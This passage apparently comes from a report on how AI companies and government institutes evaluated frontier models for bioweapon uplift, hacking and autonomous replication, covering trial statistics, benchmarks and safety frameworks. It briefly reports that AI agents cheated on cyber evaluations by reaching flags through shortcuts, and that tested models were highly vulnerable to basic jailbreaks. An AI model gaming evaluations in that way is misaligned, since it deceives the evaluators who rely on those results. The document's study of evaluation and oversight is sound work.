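That makes the second choice, judging written answers instead of laboratory work, harder to justify. If information is not what attackers lack, a better written answer may not bring them much closer to a weapon. But a model might help most when an experiment has just failed in the laboratory, which a written task cannot capture. Written tests could therefore overstate or understate the danger. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people doing basic protocols and saw no benefit from Claude, but the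 internet-only participants did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people think. A pilot with eight people doing basic tasks is very weak evidence, and larger laboratory trials came only in 2025 and 2026. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) go further, warning that safety assessments that count on attackers lacking hands-on knowledge may create false security. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed the complex chemistry needed for a bomb.

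Expert grading could distort both the accuracy and completeness scores. A virologist from Gryphon scored the answers against a rubric without knowing who had used GPT-4, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. But anyone who missed an early step got no points for later steps in that section. This rule was partly realistic, since a failed first step usually ruins an experiment, but Walsh pointed out that someone who made one early mistake could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. If GPT-4 had helped people with the later steps only, the accuracy score might not have shown it. The completeness score could instead overstate GPT-4's help, because language models write at length while people leave out details they know. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had made people better informed or just made their answers longer.

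Last, OpenAI had to decide what score should cause concern. Only a 10 out of 10 meant that a participant had fully completed the task, but OpenAI chose 8 because it considered scores close to 10 worrying too. A cut-off of 7 gave similar results, and on most tasks too few people reached 9 or 10 for a useful comparison. More people reached 8 with GPT-4 on almost every task, but none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI had no evidence linking an 8 to success in the real world, and it had not said beforehand how large an increase would matter. It listed this as an unsolved problem.

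### The dispute over significance

News coverage was mostly reassuring. *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* (Anders, 2024) called the result good news, "sort of". The psychologist Gary Marcus thought the data should worry people and that OpenAI had hidden a real effect by using the wrong statistical test.

He criticized the use of the Bonferroni correction. If researchers run ten independent tests on something that has no effect, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, they have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so with ten tests each result has to meet a standard of 0.5%. OpenAI applied the correction and found nothing significant, but it disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made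 no correction.

Marcus argued that the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had an obvious one, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and needed only one test. He is right that this was the natural main question, and adding up the five tasks would also have averaged out some of the noise in each. But OpenAI measured five outcomes in two cohorts and did not report choosing total accuracy as the main outcome in advance. Choosing it after seeing the data would bring back some of the problem the correction is meant to solve. A larger study of experts with a single test registered beforehand, which Marcus proposed, would settle the matter.

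Some of his other evidence is weaker. On each of the five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it, and Marcus compared this to five coin flips all landing heads, a 1-in-32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the five results were not independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to include slightly better biologists, it would probably have led on all five. Marcus also highlighted one task on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference and five experts were going to reach that score anyway, at least four of them would be in the GPT-4 group by chance about 17% of the time.

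The bigger problem was the study's size. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference they can detect with that power is roughly

d = (z₁ + z₂) × √(2/n),

where d is measured in standard deviations (the usual spread of scores within a group), n is the number of people in each group, z₁ depends on how strict the test is, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. With 25 people per group and an ordinary two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96 and d comes to 0.79.

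OpenAI used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and are a little more sensitive. It did not state how many comparisons it corrected for. Accuracy alone involved ten, from five tasks and two cohorts, and all five measures together would make 50. With a small adjustment for sample size, the detectable differences are:

| Comparisons corrected for | One-sided test | Two-sided test |
|---|---|---|
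| None | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.07 |
| 50 | 1.17 | 1.24 |

If GPT-4 had really improved scores on a task by half a standard deviation, OpenAI's one-sided test would have detected it about 54% of the time without a correction, 19% of the time after correcting for ten comparisons and 8% of the time after correcting for 50. A non-significant result was therefore close to the expected result even if the model gave moderate help.

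OpenAI acknowledged most of this. It wrote that 100 participants allowed it to detect only very large effects, and that standard statistical methods guard against false positives even though a false negative could do far more harm in a test for danger. It had kept the study small partly on purpose, because each participant learns something about making biological weapons. That is a real drawback of larger trials, but it doesn't justify the words "at most" in OpenAI's summary. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups of 25 extends more than half a standard deviation above the observed difference, so the true benefit could have been well above mild.

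In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose reversing the usual priorities, so that trials guard more against missing a real effect than against a false alarm. They want trials to have 95% power, use lenient corrections for multiple comparisons, and report results with and without a correction. To claim that a model is safe, researchers would have to run an equivalence test, setting a limit in advance and showing that the effect falls within it. With groups the size of OpenAI's, even an observed difference of zero could have ruled out only effects larger than about 0.47 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation with 95% power would take about 105 people per group, or 420 for OpenAI's four-group design.

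The sample size a trial needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, and that question was still open two years after OpenAI raised it. Vaccaro and colleagues used a fivefold uplift as their example of the smallest effect that should concern safety researchers. Anthropic also set its upper threshold at fivefold, without explaining why, and considered a 2.8-fold uplift acceptable. A trial designed to detect a fivefold uplift could miss effects between those two values.

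### Question sets as the routine test

Trials with people were too slow and expensive to repeat for each new model. RAND's 15 teams could have spent up to 3,600 hours on their plans, not counting the experts' time. OpenAI needed background checks, secure rooms and specially built software. Walsh reported that OpenAI paid experts $100 an hour. Five-hour sessions for 50 experts would have cost at most $25,000, so much of the expense must have been for other things.

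Anthropic had wanted automated tests from the beginning. Its 2023 policy suggested starting with a simple multiple-choice test and running a more thorough one only if the model did well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise called for tests that could keep up with more frequent releases, with occasional "deeper dives" to check them. A question set fits this role well because testers can run it on every version of a model and compare the scores with those of older versions, without teaching anybody about weapons.

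Two sets of test questions from 2024 became common. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, and its collaborators released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They built it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has and to test "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge. Because they published the questions, they left out the most sensitive material and asked about knowledge close to it. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, made LAB-Bench, with more than 2,400 questions, to test whether AI could help biologists with ordinary research, such as reading papers, working with DNA sequences and fixing laboratory protocols.

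Neither WMDP nor LAB-Bench tests people using a model to carry out a task. A high score on WMDP shows that a model can pick out correct facts related to a dangerous subject, and a high score on LAB-Bench shows that it can solve short research problems that are clearly stated and come with possible answers. Neither score shows whether a beginner would know what to ask or could act on the reply. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the human baseline on LAB-Bench tasks and beat it on some, yet in a small trial even the best plan that a participant wrote with the model contained mistakes that would have made the plan fail.

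Luca Righetti, then at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder that had paid for LAB-Bench, argued in August 2024 that this ambiguity would recur with each harder test. For example, when a model passes a test of facts, critics can say that knowing facts is different from knowing protocols. Companies then write a harder test, and when a model passes that one, critics can say that correcting an expert's protocol is different from teaching a beginner. Righetti worried that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify expensive safeguards.

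He suggested designing a convincing test first and working backwards. His example was a large trial in which beginners get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. But if both groups succeeded, as both did on the much easier tasks in Anthropic's pilot, the trial would show a serious danger but no uplift from AI.

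### Three tests of o1-preview

OpenAI soon provided an example of the problem Righetti had described. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, an early version of a model that works through a long chain of thought before answering, according to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*. OpenAI rated its weapons risk "medium", meaning that the model could help experts. A "high" rating would have meant that it could help people with basic training, and OpenAI's policy would have required further safeguards before release. OpenAI ruled out a "high" rating on the grounds that a model cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills. A laboratory study was still under way, so OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests.

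Righetti asked whether each test was clearly easier than helping a beginner make a weapon, and whether the model clearly failed it. A score can serve as evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if both answers are yes.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory protocols, from LAB-Bench) | 57% | 74.5%, or 81% for the final version | About 79%, with internet |
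| Gryphon's test of unwritten laboratory knowledge | 66.7% | 69.1% | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA experiments, from LAB-Bench) | 39.4% | 39.4% | About 60%, with specialist software |

On ProtocolQA, the easiest test to compare, the final model did about as well as experts. OpenAI's report did not mention this, and Righetti made the comparison using an expert score from FutureHouse. Gryphon's test had no expert score, so nobody could tell whether 69% was a failure. An expert score matters because other question sets contain many errors. Righetti cited a review that found only 43% of the virology questions in one widely used set were free of errors.

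Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap, and it fails the first question. FutureHouse wrote it to challenge professional biologists, who may need ten minutes to an hour per item. Some weapons also require no cloning, so a model could do badly on the test and still be useful to a beginner. The score was also imprecise because the set has only 41 questions. The 95% interval around 39.4% runs from roughly 25% to 55%, which still leaves the model below the experts.

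Testing the model alone may also underestimate what a person could do with it. In OpenAI's earlier results on long written biology questions, beginners scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o's help, while GPT-4o by itself scored about zero in a later report. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between the two reports, so the contrast is only suggestive. It is consistent with OpenAI's explanation in January that it used human participants because people can rephrase questions and correct a model's mistakes.

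None of this shows that o1-preview could have helped a beginner build a weapon. Righetti said he could not tell, and doubted that OpenAI could either. He also credited the company with publishing enough for others to check its reasoning. The fault was in how OpenAI used the tests. An easy-to-run first screen works if a good score leads to a more demanding test, but o1-preview did well on at least one screen and OpenAI released it before the more demanding test was ready.

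### Which year's internet?

The written baseline changed over the same period. In July 2023 Anthropic compared access to its model with access to the internet. Two months later its policy referred to "today's baseline", meaning the search engines and textbooks of 2023, and a footnote excluded other companies' advanced AI. The baseline could still move if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available without AI, and Anthropic could then decide that a model needed weaker safeguards than before.

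In the main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the threshold became the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, with no stated comparison. In April 2025, OpenAI instead defined its threshold for beginners as meaningful help relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. The same document compares the productivity of OpenAI's own researchers with a 2024 baseline, so the company picked the reference year separately for each risk.

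The main argument for a fixed year is that, with a moving baseline, a large total increase can go unnoticed because each step is small. In its footnote, Anthropic similarly warned of a "race to the bottom" if each company could excuse its model by pointing to everyone else's. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, the model's uplift was about 2.5 against the internet-only group but would have been 1.5 against the group using the weaker Sonnet 4. Three successive releases, each with an uplift of 1.5 over the one before, would have a combined uplift of about 3.4. That is above Anthropic's limit of 2.8, though each release would be well below the limit when compared only with its predecessor.

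The argument against a fixed baseline year is that it stops describing the choice a company faces. If a new model is far more useful than the internet of 2021 but no better than a model anyone can already download, holding it back would do little to stop an attacker. A fixed baseline also does not establish how much danger is acceptable overall, and choosing a different year would not change that. *Responsible Scaling*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that Anthropic sometimes defined risk relative to a world without AI rather than in absolute terms.

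Old baselines are also hard to recreate. Testers can block chatbots, but today's web pages include text written by AI, and participants bring knowledge and habits from using it. A control group may therefore do better than people would have done in 2021, which would make a new model's uplift look smaller than it is under OpenAI's definition. Testers could partly solve this by keeping the internet-only group and adding another that uses the best freely available model. They could then compare the new model's users with the first group to see how much AI as a whole has changed the risk, and with the second to see how much the new model would add.

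## How the practices spread to other companies and to governments, 2023–2025

For three months Anthropic was the only company with a published policy of this kind. By December 2025 twelve companies had one, and the British and American governments had institutes running similar tests. The people behind the first policy had wanted the practice to spread. A week after Anthropic's policy took effect, METR, then called ARC Evals, published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The group hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Outsiders would then compare the policies, companies would learn from following them, and governments could draw on that experience when they wrote rules.

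ARC Evals thought a good policy should cover five things: the abilities a developer could not yet handle safely, the protections it relied on, the tests that would give early warning, what it would do if its protections were no longer adequate (including whether it was prepared to pause), and how outsiders could check that it followed the policy. The group also wrote that it did not intend such policies to replace regulation. It edited that paragraph after readers worried that it would seem to argue that they should.

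### The first three frameworks

In October 2023, shortly before hosting the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government published guidance for companies that included the same idea, which it called "responsible capability scaling". In an update for the summit, OpenAI announced a new team, Preparedness, to track risks from more capable models. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out on 17 May 2024, four days before the second summit opened in Seoul, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks.

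| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Misuse, starting with biology; autonomous replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biology; cyberattacks; AI research |
| Threshold for help to beginners in biology | No separate one; access must "substantially increase" the risk of deliberate catastrophe | "Meaningfully improved assistance" that lets anyone with basic training create a threat | "Significantly enabling" a non-expert to develop known threats |
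| When to retest | Every 4x of effective compute and every 3 months | At any rise above 2x in effective compute, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | Every 6x of effective compute and every 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Buffer before real danger | 6x | No figure; forecasts instead | 6x, or 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Who decides | Board approves changes to the policy; a named officer oversees compliance | Chief executive; board can reverse | Not stated |

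OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept the basic design. Both set levels of ability in advance, planned tests to detect them, and linked each level to safeguards against theft and misuse. Both also counted abilities that fine-tuning could bring out in a model.

Some details carried over as well. OpenAI's lowest CBRN rating was for a model no more useful than existing resources, and its examples of those resources were the same two Anthropic had given, textbooks and search engines. Its sample scorecard, which contained no real results, included several tests called "GPT vs search". OpenAI also defined catastrophe partly as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the figure Anthropic had used in September and Shevlane and colleagues had used before that. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, objected that Anthropic had given no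 rigorous justification for its figures. Without one, a company that would benefit from looser rules could argue for higher figures.

The retesting intervals differed, and none of the companies explained its choice. If a developer increased effective compute 100-fold, OpenAI's rule would require six tests along the way, Anthropic's three and Google DeepMind's two. Google DeepMind noted that a 6x increase corresponds to a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times larger. That fits the common rule that model size should grow with the square root of computation, since √6 is about 2.4. This may explain why 6x was a convenient interval, but it doesn't show that waiting that long between tests was safe.

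Google DeepMind's 6x buffer was no larger than the interval between its tests, so it lacked the margin that Anthropic's schedule left. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute, so that the warning tests have to trigger by 10 units. A model tested at 9.9 units might not trigger them. Under Google DeepMind's schedule, the next test would come at 59.4 units, when the model was almost dangerous, and any training during the test could push it past 60. Under Anthropic's 4x schedule, the next test would come at 39.6 units, and the model could still be trained with about 1.5x more compute before it became dangerous. Google DeepMind also designed its buffer to cover either 6x more compute or three months of fine-tuning, but a developer might well do both between tests.

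The companies placed autonomous replication at very different points on their scales. Anthropic would move a model to ASL-3 if it showed early signs of this ability in the laboratory. OpenAI rated a model that could acquire resources and complete a varied chain of actions only "medium", which still allowed release. A model that could survive and replicate in the wild was "critical", the top rating. Google DeepMind set its threshold at a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. All three definitions resemble the one ARC Evals had tested, but the same model could have faced different restrictions at each company.

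OpenAI gave each model two ratings, one before safeguards and one after. It could release a model rated "high" before safeguards if the safeguards lowered the rating to "medium". The decision therefore depended on how well OpenAI could test both the model's abilities and the safeguards.

Neither OpenAI's framework nor Google DeepMind's included Anthropic's pass marks, with their five autonomy tasks, ten tries and pass rate of one half. OpenAI's sample scorecard set no real pass marks, and Google DeepMind promised to define its tests later and have the whole framework working by early 2025. This made their policies easier to revise, but outsiders could work out how often the tests would miss a dangerous model only for Anthropic's policy.

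Google DeepMind also weakened the commitment to pause. If a model triggered a warning before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or release, or adopt further measures such as more precise tests. It did not say who would choose. OpenAI was much clearer about who would decide. A Safety Advisory Group would make recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate would make the decision, and the board could reverse it. The advisory group could not block decisions, and OpenAI's leadership could act without consulting it.

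### The Seoul pledge

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned the common design into a pledge. The signatories promised to assess severe risks, set thresholds at which those risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay within them, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company also had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

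Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* described the signatories as coming from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. The pledge gave companies that had never run a dangerous-capability test a deadline and a list of contents. It did not specify which abilities to test, what baseline to use, how often to test or what score should count. Companies could look to the three existing frameworks for answers.

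METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in August 2024, showed newcomers what a framework usually contained. It set passages from the three frameworks side by side under eight headings, such as "Covered Threat Models" and "Full Capability Elicitation during Evaluations". METR had already proposed the idea of such frameworks and advised Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In 2025 it released a complete template that any company could use without permission.

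METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) lists twelve published frameworks. Ten came from the 16 original signatories, and the other two came from Magic, a start-up building coding models, and the chipmaker NVIDIA. The six signatories not on the list were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

The general form of these policies spread further than the parts that could restrict a company's actions. All twelve companies described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Only nine had capability thresholds, eight had conditions for halting development, and seven said they would try to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Cohere's framework dealt largely with more ordinary harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs.

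Some of the later wording is so close to an earlier framework that coincidence is unlikely. Microsoft used OpenAI's four ratings, and its CBRN definitions follow almost the same sequence:

| Rating | OpenAI, 2023 | Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Helps existing experts create a known threat | Helps an existing expert develop a known threat |
| High | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with a STEM education develop a known one |
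| Critical | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or anyone create a known one, or completes the engineering work itself | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or makes a known one much easier for a low-skilled person |

Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and sold OpenAI's models, so it had good reason to use OpenAI's scale. But Microsoft left out the case in which a model connected to laboratory equipment does the work without people. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" likewise resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels", at least in name.

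Meta instead began with a catastrophic outcome, worked out the scenarios that could produce it, and asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of them. This shows that a company could sign the Seoul pledge and still choose its own design. The word "uniquely" makes the threshold hard to reach, since a model that greatly helps an attacker may not be the only possible source of that help.

Autonomous replication, the subject of the first tests, became less prominent among companies. In METR's 2025 comparison, the most common subjects were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and only some companies still covered replication. Among governments, it was still gaining attention. According to METR's 2024 edition, the Seoul ministerial statement discussed "autonomous replication and adaptation" as a severe risk, using the term that ARC Evals had introduced in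 its first public report nine months earlier. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that 27 nations had agreed in the same statement to work towards shared risk thresholds.

### Shared testers, questions and software

Frameworks contain little detail on how to build a test, and companies often turned to the same few specialists for that. ARC Evals had tested both GPT-4 and Claude. Gryphon Scientific, which wrote the tasks for OpenAI's biology study, also examined Claude for Anthropic and worked with the British taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, supplied virology questions that both OpenAI and Anthropic used. Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular, built hacking tests for both.

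Companies shared contractors because few people could write a realistic test about a dangerous virus, and fewer still could do it securely. Sharing a contractor also made it easier to compare companies' models. But a contractor's mistakes can affect several companies at once. If models from OpenAI and Anthropic both score high on the same virology questions, that is good evidence that both models can answer them, but the second score is no further evidence that the questions measure danger.

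Public question sets spread more easily still, because anyone can download them. In April 2025 a report by the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had founded in 2023, named LAB-Bench and WMDP as commonly used tests of biological ability. The report drew mainly on the practices of the Forum's members and described three common types of assessment. One type compares a model with older ones. "Bottleneck" assessments test for a particular skill that attackers lack, and in "threat simulations" people attempt a long stretch of an attack with and without a model.

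The Forum suggested a rough order for these methods, from the comparison, which takes few resources, to the simulation, which takes many. This resembles the staged testing Anthropic proposed in 2023. The Forum also warned that benchmarks represent real-world risk incompletely and said that other methods could be equally valid if they rigorously connected evidence to conclusions. Even so, a report of this kind can make a practice look more established than the evidence justifies. Companies develop a method, their industry body describes it as common, and companies then cite the industry body. The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, added a Forum brief to its references.

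The practices also spread through software. In May 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute released Inspect, a free program for running tests on AI models. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them (its instructions, tools and number of steps) and a "scorer" that grades the result. Because these parts are separate, a tester can run another organisation's tasks on a new model, or keep the tasks and improve the solver. A public library of tests for Inspect later included WMDP, LAB-Bench and hacking challenges from Google DeepMind. METR, which had built its own testing software, later moved to Inspect.

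Inspect encourages everyone to use one format, but it also makes individual tests easier to replace, since a better set of tasks can run on the same software. It may help preserve kinds of test that fit the format easily, such as questions with answers a program can grade, more than it helps preserve long trials with people.

### What the government institutes did differently

The UK institute published its first results on 20 May 2024, the day before the Seoul summit. It had tested five publicly available models on their knowledge of chemistry and biology, their ability to help with cyberattacks, and their ability to act as agents. The companies were testing for much the same things. The institute also tried to get around the models' safeguards and found all five highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks.

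The institute tested the models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in biology and chemistry, and several did about as well as people with PhD-level training. Anthropic and OpenAI had used internet search as their baseline instead. Comparing a model with experts measures its relative knowledge, but not how much better an attacker would do with it. The models also solved hacking exercises meant for secondary-school students but struggled with university-level ones. Two completed short agent tasks, such as simple software problems, but none completed the more complex ones.

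The institute identified the models only by colour and set no thresholds that would require a company to act. This suited its position, because it depended on companies' cooperation and had no power to stop a release. Its results informed decisions that others would make, whereas a company's framework, at least on paper, connects a test result to the company's own decision.

Its first published joint tests with the US institute followed that autumn. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release in December. They tested both models' capabilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and also tested Claude's safeguards. This time they named the models and published detailed reports. They did not rate either model as safe or unsafe.

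The US institute relied heavily on test material that companies could also use, including biology questions from LAB-Bench and 40 hacking challenges from a public set called Cybench. Claude solved 13 of the 40 challenges (32.5%) and o1 solved 18 (45%), while the best of the older models used for comparison solved 14 (35%). Such a comparison can show whether a new model is far ahead of models already on the market, but a company that uses it to clear a release is also assuming that those older models were safe, which the comparison doesn't test.

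The UK institute added its own private tests, which it could run on different companies' models. This was probably the institutes' most useful departure from company practice, because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen and has less opportunity to choose the test that makes its model look best. The institutes still had limited time with each model, and the companies decided whether to give them access.

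People also moved between these organisations. In April 2024 the US government appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of ARC, as head of AI safety at its institute. ARC Evals had credited him with many of the ideas in responsible scaling policies. The US institute's tests for similar dangers therefore did not provide a fully independent second opinion.

### Did other companies copy Anthropic?

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards" and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so "within a few months". OpenAI did so after three months and Google DeepMind after eight.

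Some independent evidence supports Anthropic's statement. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, but did not name them. Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's policy in a footnote, along with the UK guidance, ARC Evals' proposal and OpenAI's framework, and thanked METR for its expertise.

The evidence suggests that OpenAI drew more on ARC Evals than on Anthropic. OpenAI acknowledged other organisations for publishing "Responsible Scaling Policies", but linked those words to ARC Evals' post. *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, found OpenAI's framework structurally similar to ARC Evals' outline. Anthropic had said in 2023 that ARC Evals' framework "inspired our approach", so the two companies' policies may be similar partly because both followed ARC Evals. Anthropic did show that a company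 could adopt such a policy, and that may have mattered more than the policy's wording. But OpenAI was preparing for a summit and had made safety commitments at the White House in July, so it might have published something similar anyway.

Shared threats may explain why nearly all the companies test for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, which governments were also worried about. They don't explain why all three early frameworks measure progress in effective compute, why two of them retest every three months, or why Microsoft's CBRN ratings follow OpenAI's so closely. But companies that were merely copying would probably not have chosen three different increases in effective compute as the trigger for retesting.

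Shared experts explain much of the rest. Staff from all three companies wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* with ARC in May 2023, before any company had a framework. Its first two authors, Toby Shevlane and Sebastian Farquhar, later contributed to Google DeepMind's framework, which partly followed the company's own earlier research, including the idea of early-warning tests.

The basic design therefore came from a small group of people who worked together, and later companies copied some of the details from one another. This is enough for Arthur's mechanism to operate, because later adopters responded to earlier ones. Twelve similar frameworks are weak evidence that the design is sound, because the companies did not reach it separately.

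### How the frameworks compare with other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each company on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. For each of the 780 scores, the team recorded the supporting passages, its reasoning and a suggested improvement.

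Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched whichever framework was best on each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
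| Overall | 18% | 54% |

These scores measure what companies wrote down, which may be better or worse than what they do. The scores also depend on judgement. The criteria came from an earlier proposal by a group that included Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and a company with good reasons to disagree with that proposal could score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. The comparison between companies is more informative than how far each falls short of 100%, because it uses practices that at least one AI company had already adopted.

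Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The early frameworks had set thresholds for what a model can do, and later companies mostly did the same. IAPS had suggested defining safety levels by amounts of risk instead, so that a model might count as ASL-4 if its risk before safeguards exceeded 1 in 10,000 a year, and as ASL-3 if it exceeded 1 in 1 million. Such numbers would let outsiders judge whether a company was being reckless. But someone would have to estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster, and a precise figure based on little evidence could be worse than an honest description of an ability, so the companies' reluctance is easier to defend than some of their other omissions.

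Most companies also scored near zero on looking for dangers they had not already listed, although OpenAI had promised in 2023 to search continually for "unknown unknowns". The governance results are harder to excuse, because companies could have appointed an executive responsible for risk without any advance in the science of testing. The median score for having one was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Anthropic had created a Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, who had to report any deficiencies to the board every quarter. Two years later, only G42, Cohere and Microsoft mentioned a similar role, and none described it in detail.

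## Measuring cyber and autonomous ability by hacking contests and task length, 2023–2026

The frontier safety frameworks committed companies to testing for hacking and autonomous work, but gave little detail on how. Testers took many of their hacking tests from contests known as capture the flag. METR began measuring autonomous work by the longest task a model could finish, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) later applied METR's measure to hacking. By 2026 the best models were finishing nearly all of the longest tasks available.

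### Capture the flag

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player gets a program or server with a deliberate flaw and has to exploit it to reach a hidden piece of text, the flag. Security professionals already used these exercises for teaching and competition. The exercises also suited AI testers because a program can check the flag, so no expert has to grade the work. New contests every year supply fresh exercises, and contest records show how quickly human teams solved each one, which gives a rough measure of difficulty. Biology testers had none of these advantages. In OpenAI's 2024 study, virologists had to grade the answers, and there was no record of how hard the tasks were for other people.

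Google DeepMind used such exercises in an early set of tests on its Gemini 1.0 models. Phuong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, tested both hacking and "self-proliferation", which is close to what ARC Evals called autonomous replication. They divided long tasks into milestones and gave partial credit for each one an agent reached. Partial credit helps a test give early warning, because a model can improve a great deal on a long task and still score zero if only completion counts. They also collected forecasts of when models would acquire these abilities, which others could check later. They reported early warning signs in the Gemini models but no strong dangerous capabilities.

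*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024), from Stanford University, is the best-known public set of exercises. It contains 40, taken from four professional-level contests held between 2022 and 2024. OpenAI and the UK institute were already sorting exercises into secondary-school, university and professional levels, but they had not released the exercises, so nobody else could run the same tests.

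In Cybench, an agent works on a computer stocked with security tools. It reads the task, then writes commands and sees their results until it submits an answer or runs out of turns. It scores 1 if the answer is the right flag and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues rated each task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team in the contest took. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

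First solve times predicted the results well. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes, while most attempts at the quicker exercises succeeded. But a first solve time reflects only the fastest of many teams, and an ordinary professional working alone might need far longer. Eleven minutes on this scale could therefore mean an hour or more on a scale based on typical experts.

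Cybench also gives partial credit, through a series of questions leading up to the flag. In one example, GPT-4o answered four of five correctly, including the last, whose answer was the flag. It failed to identify the file that contained a flaw, but the next question named that file. A guided success is therefore weaker evidence than an unguided one, because the questions can reveal part of the solution.

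A related weakness of automatic scoring is that checking only the flag doesn't show whether the agent exploited the intended flaw or found a shortcut. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Someone therefore has to review what the agents did, so these exercises lose some of the convenience that made them attractive.

### From single puzzles to simulated networks

Zhang and colleagues argued that carefully chosen exercises can effectively stand in for real hacking, and some of theirs involve flaws found in real software. They also acknowledged that each exercise typically requires one skill in a self-contained setting. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, listed other shortcomings, including too little realism and complexity and poor representation of defenders' monitoring.

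Contest players are also given a target, and they know that it has a flaw and that someone has solved the exercise before. A real attacker has to decide where to look, may find nothing, and may need to stay unnoticed for weeks. Contest results can therefore overstate a model's ability to run a long operation. They can also understate what it could do to easier targets, since a model that fails at professional puzzles might still break into a poorly maintained system.

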